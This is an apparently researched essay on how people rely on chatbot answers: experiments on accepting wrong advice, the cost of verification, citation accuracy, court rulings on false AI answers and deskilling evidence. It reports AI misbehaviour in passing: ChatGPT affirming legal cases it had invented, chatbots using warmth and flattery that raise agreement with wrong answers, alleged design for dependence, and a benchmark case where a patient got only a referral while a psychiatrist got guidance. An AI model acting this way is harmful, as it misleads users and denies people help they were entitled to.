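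| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
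| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost never declined to answer, and they also gave fewer correct answers. The wrong advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. The second experiment also asked people how confident they were. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

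Money made people more careful about the advice. In the third experiment, they asked for it on about 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and gave more correct answers. Money had less effect on how often they declined. It clearly increased declining only in the third experiment, where reminders appeared before every question, and among people with AI in the fourth. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that the increase would be smaller when they had AI. That difference did not appear in any of the three experiments.

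Answering instead of saying "I don't know" cost people money, especially those with AI. In the third experiment, people without AI were right on 27 percent of the questions and wrong on 32 percent, so they lost about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI were right on 16 percent and wrong on 76 percent, and lost about 36 cents. Both groups would have done better on average by declining every question.

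Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants could judge the tool only by what they knew about it. Someone who has found that chatbots usually answer factual questions correctly has a reason to stop saying "I don't know" when one gives a definite answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the advice is usually right. Their experiments also cannot measure error sensitivity, because participants saw almost no right answers from the model.

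### Friendly answers and the decision to check

Someone who doubts an answer can look it up, and designers can make that easier. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The answer was written in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants were also split into four groups. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, one had to click that button before continuing, and one had neither the icon nor the button.

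People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, which nearly half of those given the choice did.

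People who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click the optional button, so checking may not explain all of their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. But every answer was false, so the experiment cannot show whether checking helped people recognise false answers or made them distrust the assistant in general. Checking a correct answer might also lower trust if people found the evidence hard to follow.

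In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that got three right and three wrong. That error rate seems high, but participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. 82 opened at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants were no more likely to open these websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Visiting more of them was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting other AI sources was.

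Yazan and colleagues also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and praised the questions. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. They present this as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though not quite statistically significant. A warm style may therefore make people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong, without much changing their error sensitivity. That would help users of an accurate chatbot and harm users of an inaccurate one.

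Believing that a question was hard for the chatbot made participants much less likely to accept its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Their idea of which questions are hard for chatbots was therefore a poor guide to which answers to reject.

### Whether rare errors excuse the habit

One objection to all these experiments is that their chatbots were wrong much more often than good systems are, half the time in two of the projects and almost always in the other two. If someone's usual chatbot is right 95 percent of the time on the questions she asks, following it may be a sensible habit that fails in the experiments only because researchers arranged for the chatbot to give wrong answers.

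In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, counting both those where it was right and those where it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 percent. If the chatbot had been wrong only 5 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved 69 percent. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that people would solve more of these puzzles if they stopped using chatbots.

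Rarer errors also make caution less worthwhile. For User B to do better than User A, a wrong answer had to be about 2.4 times as bad as losing a right one. That ratio rises to 12 if the chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers, and to 125 if it is wrong once in 1,000. It makes sense to save scrutiny for questions where a mistake would be serious. The effects of money suggest that people do this to some extent, even for 10 or 20 cents.

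But the objection doesn't show that people would notice a wrong answer outside the laboratory. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody told participants when the chatbot was wrong, so they probably treated it much like any other chatbot. If so, the experiment shows how they normally respond to a wrong answer, however rarely they get one. People may be more likely to notice an error when they know the subject, or when a mistake would cost them more than a few cents. They may be less likely to notice one if they haven't seen an error for months, because they have less reason to look.

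A chatbot can also average 95 percent and still be much less reliable on some subjects. The stronger models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions correctly, but all three were wrong about which vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. She drives a 2008 Toyota Aygo, but GPT-5.5 said a scooter, Claude said a 2016 Toyota Auris, and Gemini said she has no car of her own and takes the bus. A user who had just received several good answers about films would have had little reason to doubt any of these, although asking a second model would have revealed the disagreement.

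People also get little practice at spotting rare errors. The participants who improved most in Shaw and Nave's experiments learned immediately after every puzzle whether they were right. If a chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a person who asks it ten questions a day gets a wrong answer about every 100 days, and may never find out which it was. She has almost no opportunity to learn what its mistakes look like, and going a long time without noticing one is weak evidence that she would notice one if it occurred.

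When wrong answers are rare, researchers have trouble measuring how often a person accepts them. To estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, they would need to see the person respond to about 100 wrong answers. At an error rate of 5 percent, that takes about 2,000 answers, and at 0.1 percent, about 100,000. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* describes an experiment with a more realistic error rate, in which 15 people judged 30 answers about Alzheimer's disease and only two of the answers were wrong. That gives 30 responses to wrong answers in total. If people accepted the wrong answer in half of those cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 68 percent.

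As models improve, it gets harder to find wrong answers to test people on. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions from an existing collection that chatbots had answered wrongly, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. Planting errors, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes, would provide enough wrong answers. But people who see many planted errors may become more alert than usual, and their scores would then overstate how often they notice mistakes in ordinary use.

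## Whether an answer can be checked, traced and contested

A reader who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong may still discover the mistake later or get it corrected. She may have a re-check route, meaning a way to test the answer without relying on the source that gave it. She may know the answer's provenance, meaning where the claim came from and how it reached her. She may also be able to challenge the answer and get it corrected (contestability), and to obtain a remedy from whoever is responsible if it harms her (recourse). People often group these four under transparency, but any of them can exist without the others.

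Suppose a chatbot tells a user, without naming a source, that her library closes at six. She can phone the library to check, but she can't trace the claim, and she has no recourse if she finds the doors locked. A biography may quote a politician's private remark and cite the page of a diary. The reader can trace the quotation, but the diarist and the politician are both dead, so she can't test the diarist's memory or challenge it. Or suppose a health insurer refuses to cover someone because of a secret risk score. The customer can't recalculate the score or learn what went into it, but she can appeal to an ombudsman who can overturn the refusal.

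### Asking the chatbot again

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but it can vouch for a false answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe two lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned the cases, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

Goldman's likelihood ratios show why this check is weak. Suppose an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, and that the chatbot, when asked again, stands by 98 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. If it stands by this answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only to 92 percent. If it backs down, the chance falls to 47 percent. The check is therefore useful mainly as a warning when the chatbot changes its answer, and that warning is weaker if the chatbot tends to give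 way to any user who sounds doubtful.

A follow-up question is more useful if it leads the user to a source outside the chatbot. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recommends asking for the source of every number and the exact sentence that supports it. He warns that a chatbot can invent both, so the user still has to open the source to check the answer.

### What a check costs

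Illingworth's own example shows how easily a reader can miss that an answer needs checking. In April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written, and it reported that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The paper is a study of poems about environmental change that two community groups wrote in workshops, and it did not examine memory. Anyone who opened the paper could have discovered this, but Illingworth thinks he noticed the error only because he was a co-author.

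He estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare errors are:

Minutes spent per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors that the check catches)

If 5 percent of answers are wrong and a two-minute check catches 80 percent of the mistakes, a user spends an average of 50 minutes checking for each error she catches. If only 1 percent are wrong, she spends more than four hours. That is far too long for film trivia, but reasonable if an error could put her in hospital. A way of checking answers that takes an hour, or costs as much as a doctor's appointment, may protect very few people even if it is open to everyone.

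Some checks also require expertise. A lawyer can quickly find out that a case does not exist. Karnatak and colleagues point out that if the case is real but the chatbot has misapplied it, she has to find the relevant passage, decide whether it is part of the binding ruling, and check that no later decision has overturned it. By then she has done much of the research she wanted the tool to do.

Not everyone has to do this checking, because one person's check can be enough for many. A patient can rely on a drug database that pharmacists review without reviewing it herself. But she needs some reason to think that the reviewers checked the claim she is relying on and that she would hear about any mistake they found. If reviewers test a chatbot on other questions, that gives her no reason to think either is true of the answer it gives her privately.

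### A check that needs no trust in the prover

Computer-checked mathematics shows how good a check by someone else can be. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, far more than most readers could verify. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in the Lean programming language in 24 days. The Lean version is about 43.1 million lines long.

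Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to know how careful those agents were. A reader still has to trust the kernel, but she can rerun it on Axiom's public code.

The work also tested the published human proofs. Axiom found 34 noteworthy deviations from them, along with many minor slips. The most serious deviation concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by another route. Specialists had relied on this faulty literature for generations, but the theorem turned out to be true.

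The kernel cannot check whether a theorem states what its authors meant. The classification sorts finite simple groups into four kinds: cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups, groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Each of those terms needs a formal definition. The kernel would accept a proof even if "simple" were defined so narrowly that the theorem left out groups it ought to cover, or if "of Lie type" were defined so broadly that every group qualified, which would make the theorem trivial to prove and worthless.

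People also have to check which assumptions the proof uses. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean years before anyone had a formal proof. It left proofs out by using an axiom under which any proposition counts as true. This was sensible for an outline, but the same axiom could also be used to "prove" that 1 equals 2. A reader therefore needs to confirm that the finished theorem does not depend on such an axiom, and Lean can list the axioms it uses.

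Mathematicians still have to do these tasks, but they need to read only the statement, its definitions and the list of axioms, a tiny part of the 43.1 million lines. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes another team, based at Tsinghua University, that has formalised four major theorems towards the same classification. The team counts judging whether a translation is faithful to its source among its main difficulties, and its system stops and hands doubtful passages to people. The team also had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts.

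Recording the source of each formal statement makes that comparison easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a later project on algebraic geometry, uses permanent tags to link each formal definition and theorem to the passage it represents in the human text. A mathematician who doubts a definition can go straight to the original and compare the two.

Few everyday questions can be checked this way. A programmer might prove that a drug checker always returns what its database contains, but no proof can show that the database is right about the woman's two tablets. She depends on evidence from patients and laboratories for that, so she needs to know where the answer came from.

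### Whether cited sources support the answer

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, but researchers who follow them find that the source is often real but does not support the claim. In a preregistered study described by Karnatak and colleagues, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research tools built to ground their answers in legal documents, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The tools hallucinated in response to between 17 and 33 percent of the queries. That count includes both invented sources and real ones that did not support the attached statement, so it is not a pure measure of bad citations.

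Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured support more directly in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They asked seven models 800 medical questions and used an AI pipeline, which they compared with doctors' judgments, to assess whether sources supported statements in about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Between 50 and 90 percent of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. Those models are old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower. Illingworth says he used to get references that did not exist but now hardly ever does.

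He now mostly sees summaries that cite real sources but exaggerate their findings, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals. In one part of that study, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles. Claude models stayed close to the originals, but newer models did worse on the whole, so a model can get better at finding sources without reporting them more accurately.

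A cited source can support a false statement or fail to support a true one, since a model may accurately repeat a source's mistake or get a fact right but cite the wrong page. A citation lets a reader identify the source, but she still has to decide whether to trust it, and the citation helps only if she or somebody else can assess it.

Suppose, again, that an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, and that the chatbot attaches a link to 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. A link alone raises the chance that the answer is right to only 90.5 percent. Suppose also that the linked sources support 90 percent of the right answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones. If someone opens the link and finds that the source supports the answer, the chance rises to 97 percent, so almost all the value of the citation here comes from someone reading the source.

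Whether a citation helps also depends on the kind of source. If the chatbot cites the leaflet in the packet, the woman with the painkiller can check whether it names her blood-pressure tablet, but she probably cannot judge whether a trial in hospital patients applies to her. A link to the trial would do little for her alone, though it could help if she shows it to her pharmacist. Wikipedia's editors test its references for other readers, but no editors do this for the links in a private answer.

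### Whether inspection is necessary for warrant

Karnatak and colleagues combine several of these safeguards into an account of when reliance on generative AI is warranted. They take it for granted that the system must be accurate, and add three conditions:

- Epistemic humility. The system shows users when an answer is uncertain, outside its competence or in need of checking, and keeps doing so when they ask it to confirm.
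- Epistemic access. Users can see which evidence supports which claim, can inspect why the system retrieved those sources, and can contest the answer.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice. The system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

Karnatak and colleagues consider each condition necessary. ChatGPT failed on humility when it said the invented cases were real. The legal research tools failed on access when they cited real cases that did not support their claims. To illustrate the last condition, Karnatak and colleagues use a benchmark called IatroBench, which gave models the same clinical problem framed as a question from either a patient or a doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed guidance on safely reducing a dose, while a patient was only advised to see a professional.

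They argue that all three conditions are necessary because a system that lacks any one of them has a distinct defect, even if it meets the other two. This shows that each condition is worth having, but not that relying on a system without it is always unwarranted.

A hypothetical drug interaction checker outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". It cites nothing, and no one outside the company can see how it works. Independent testers tried it on 10,000 pairs of drugs from ordinary patients' prescriptions and found ten mistakes. The checker fails every part of epistemic access, but a pharmacist who has read the test has very good grounds for believing its next verdict about an ordinary patient. She has better grounds for believing it than for trusting her own memory, which she can't inspect very well either.

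The best objection is that a success rate can mislead people who cannot look inside the system. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone who must decide whether to take an animal home to her family. She cannot see the animal and has only the verdict of an AI system meant to tell dogs from wolves. The system has a high success rate, but all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it learned to recognise the snow. Its success rate doesn't show how it would classify a wolf photographed in summer, and the user has no way of knowing that.

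Inspection might well have exposed this fault, but so would a test with pictures of wolves on grass, which doesn't require seeing how the system works. The user didn't know whether the tests resembled her own case. If the sealed drug checker's testers had tried it only on healthy adults, the pharmacist would be in the same position with a patient who has kidney disease. So a user needs good evidence that the system is reliable on cases like hers, and she can get it from inspection or from someone's well-chosen tests.

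Karnatak and colleagues partly accept this. They say that if a company cannot disclose a system's provenance or workings, nobody should present it as trustworthy for high-stakes use unless there are alternatives, such as audits, summaries of the evidence or ways to contest the output. But if an audit can replace inspection, inspection is not strictly necessary. They could reply that the required level of access depends on context and may be very low for a thoroughly tested tool. If that level can fall to zero, however, making access a necessary condition would exclude few systems.

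The other two conditions also depend on the case. A checker that errs once in 1,000 verdicts hardly needs to express doubt, but a general chatbot does, because its reliability varies widely between questions. Warnings work only if they are informative. Karnatak and colleagues describe a tool for development researchers that at first drew on about 50 reports and declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of questions. Users took the refusals as a sign that it was not very capable. Once it could draw on more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10 percent, and users could read a refusal as a judgment about the evidence.

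Relying on a system can be warranted even when the system is epistemically unjust. The psychiatrist in the IatroBench example could be fully warranted in relying on the guidance he received, although the system treated patients worse than it treated him. The unfairness harms the patient, who gets no help. Unfairness would also affect warrant if the system were less accurate for some groups than for others, as chatbots were when voters asked about elections in Spanish. Someone in a group that gets less accurate answers needs to know the error rate for that group, because the overall rate would make her too confident.

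### What recourse adds

Recourse has more to do with whether it is sensible to act on an answer than with whether the answer is true. Suppose a user gains 1 when she acts on a right answer and loses 30 when she acts on a wrong one, and 95 percent of answers are right. On average she loses 0.55 each time she acts. If somebody reimbursed half her loss from each wrong answer, she would gain 0.20 on average, even though the answers would be no more likely to be true.

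Recourse can also improve the answers over time, because a company that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Money may cover a wasted plane ticket, but it cannot undo harms such as a missed vote or a damaged kidney.

Doctors, newspapers and chatbot companies have very different obligations to people they give wrong answers, though the details vary between countries.

| Source | Correct the error | Explain the advice | Compensate someone who followed it |
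|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Usually has a professional duty to tell the patient | Yes, so that the patient can consent | Yes, if carelessness caused the harm |
| Newspaper | Mostly under its own code, but by law for some false claims about people | No | Rarely |
| Chatbot company | By law for some false claims about people, otherwise mostly by choice | Not for an ordinary answer | Unsettled |

An Austrian woman followed a health column in the *Kronen Zeitung* that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. She kept it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, so she could not claim under the EU's product liability rules.

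### Court rulings on wrong AI answers

So far, courts have done more for people who are the subject of a chatbot's false claims than for people who believe those claims. The strongest rulings come from Germany. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich considered Google AI Overviews that associated two local publishers with scams and subscription traps. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the system had confused the publishers with other firms. None of the pages it linked to connected the publishers to these practices, so the links made the false claims look sourced when they were not.

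The Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google, holding it directly liable for its AI overviews. German courts had long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly liable for what they display (Vetrugno, 2026). An operator that merely lists other people's pages has to examine a result only after someone points out a clear violation (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The official summary of the judgment counts AI overviews as the operator's own content, which the liability exemptions in the EU's Digital Services Act do not cover (LG München I, 2026). The court also wanted to avoid leaving victims without any legal remedy, and Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). Google has said it will appeal.

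The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, and the evidence that people rarely follow references supports its decision. Even a user who opened every link would have found only that the linked pages did not contain the claim, which would not have shown that it was false.

A case in Aachen shows how contesting an AI answer can fail. On 28 August 2026 a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter in September also failed. On 24 September the regional court prohibited the statements. Pfitzer quotes the court's finding that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have detected the error if given the doctor's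 objections. Asking the same system again would have been useful here because the objections would have given it new information.

The doctor got his order in less than four weeks, but he needed a lawyer who could take the case to court and a colleague who happened to search for his name, since people can't contest a false answer they don't know about. Pfitzer advises people who find a false answer about themselves to save a screenshot with the date and search terms, because the answer may be different next time.

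American courts have been less favourable to such claims. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and to the disbelief of the journalist who received the answer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. That decision does not find Google liable.

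In the best-known ruling in favour of someone who relied on a chatbot, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. After his grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. A court might treat the case of the woman with the painkiller differently, because she asked a general chatbot about other companies' products, whereas Air Canada was informing its own customer about its own fares.

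### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it falsely presents ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable" and that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. The alleged harms include failing to discourage suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and California sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

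In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan explains that the eight states rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Their cases therefore depend mostly on what OpenAI told the public about its products, and less on whether any one answer was wrong. This fits the view that users can only rely on a system, not trust it, but can trust the company to be honest about it. A company that exaggerates how reliable its chatbot is gives people a false reason to rely on it.

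*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors. If the states win, they may force the company to change how it tests or advertises its products, which would help future users. But someone who has already followed a harmful answer may still have to bring her own case and show that the answer caused the harm.

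### European rules on explanation and complaint

European law gives people several rights against AI systems, but few help a person who asked a question and got a wrong answer. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected and to complain to a data protection authority if a company refuses. The doctor in Aachen could have used these rights, but the publishers in Munich could not, because the regulation protects individuals and not companies. The woman with the painkiller could not use them either, because the mistake was about drugs and not about her.

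The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses one of the high-risk systems listed in the act to make a decision that seriously affects them, for example about a job, a loan or health insurance. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The customer the health insurer rejected could use this right to learn something about her secret score. But when someone asks a chatbot for advice, no organisation makes a decision about them, so nobody has to explain the answer. Anyone may complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the act, but a wrong answer is not in itself a breach.

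Compensation may become easier to obtain. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the maker was careless. However, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. If a chatbot's answer leads the woman to take two tablets that are harmful in combination, a court will have to decide whether the software was defective or merely gave her bad information, as the horseradish column did its readers. The Munich court's reasoning could even count against her. Treating an answer as the company's own words helps people the answer defames, but it also makes the answer more like a newspaper article, and readers who follow bad advice in a newspaper have few legal claims.

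## When relying on AI weakens the ability to judge

People can contest a wrong answer, or sue over it, only after someone has noticed that it is wrong. If relying on AI makes them worse at noticing, reliance that was sensible at first may stop being sensible, even if the AI hasn't changed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reliance on a source is warranted partly because the user can spot its failures and turn to another source.
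2. That ability needs practice.
3. Relying on the source removes the practice.
4. Reliance can therefore use up part of its own warrant.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a pharmacist gets 70 percent of yes/no questions right and her AI tool gets 95 percent right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 percent of questions. She forms her own view first but always follows the tool. If an update cuts the tool's accuracy to 60 percent, they will disagree on 46 percent, which gives her a reason to investigate. But if lack of practice has already reduced her to guessing, they will disagree half the time both before and after the update, so she gets no warning. Her results before the update don't reveal her loss of skill either, because she follows the tool and her final answers are 95 percent accurate with or without that skill.

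### How far the premises hold

The first premise matters more for some users than for others. A hospital that audits the tool can warn the pharmacist about errors even if her own skill has weakened, and calculators are so rarely wrong that their users hardly need a warning. But nobody audits the answers a general chatbot gives the woman with the painkiller, so she has to rely more on her own ability to notice errors.

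The second premise is well supported for specific skills. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, explain that people need practice to acquire a skill and to keep it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research showing that pilots in automated cockpits got worse at skills they rarely practised, especially mental ones such as navigation. Cash and colleagues think basic abilities such as attention and working memory may be less affected. Training on one mental task hardly improves performance on others, so giving up a task may likewise do little harm beyond that task. They leave open the effects of using AI for decades or from early childhood.

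Some evidence suggests that people are already practising less, as the third premise requires. FutureEd reports that by late 2025 the average time spent on mathematical word problems had fallen by 31 percent among high-school students and 27 percent among college students, while time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. Even someone who does most of their own work may stop practising one part of it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may lose whichever narrow skill they routinely delegate first. But a person who examines each AI answer before using it still practises examining answers.

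### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability one already has, from never-skilling, which is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it. People may also have an ability and not use it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people rejected more wrong answers when they received pay and feedback, so participants without them could probably have spotted some of the errors they missed. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who knew that AI could give them incorrect information and accepted the risk.

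A low score on a test without AI can mean that someone has lost a skill, never learned it, or isn't using it, and each calls for a different remedy. A doctor who has lost a skill needs to practise it again, while a student who never learned it needs teaching. Someone who isn't using an ability may only need a reason to make the effort.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the next three months, the rate in colonoscopies done without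 AI was 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

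| Endoscopists | Before AI | Using AI | Unaided, while using AI for other patients | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not tested |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not tested | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not tested | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors no longer have AI. If so, the decline was closer to a lapse in attention than to a loss of skill.

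However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Neither study can establish the cause of its result, because neither had a comparison group that went without AI throughout. Differences between patients or seasons could explain the decline in the Polish study, and growing experience could have hidden a decline in the Norwegian one. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection but has the same problem.

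### Students who learn with AI

Experiments that randomly assign students to use AI can show cause more clearly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without it.

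Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI did the work with its help, mainly by asking for explanations. The 9 percent who had it do the work for them wrote better-rated essays at first but had no advantage in an unaided essay a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so this doesn't prove that delegation caused the difference, but it suggests a reason the two experiments disagree. Students miss out on practice when a chatbot solves their practice problems, but they can learn from its explanations.

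A third experiment found no clear effect either way. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 153 students in a mathematical proofs course got access to AI help at different times. Those with earlier access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but the groups did not differ significantly on an exam without AI (69.95 against 71.52).

Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how people work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some adults GPT-5 for a series of problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone. The figures were 71 and 77 percent in the second experiment, also on fractions, and 76 and 89 percent in the third, on reading.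 The gap may have been smaller in the second experiment because it corrected a flaw in how the first had excluded weaker participants. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, though the difference was statistically significant only in the first and third experiments.

The people who worked alone had just practised on similar problems, and those who used AI seem to have become less willing to try. Fifteen minutes is too short for them to have forgotten how to do fractions. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect less effort rather than less ability.

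*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the largest study of effects over years. It uses 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county to compare changes in scores between students who started using AI and those who never did. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 24 and 18 percent respectively, with the full losses taking about two years to appear.

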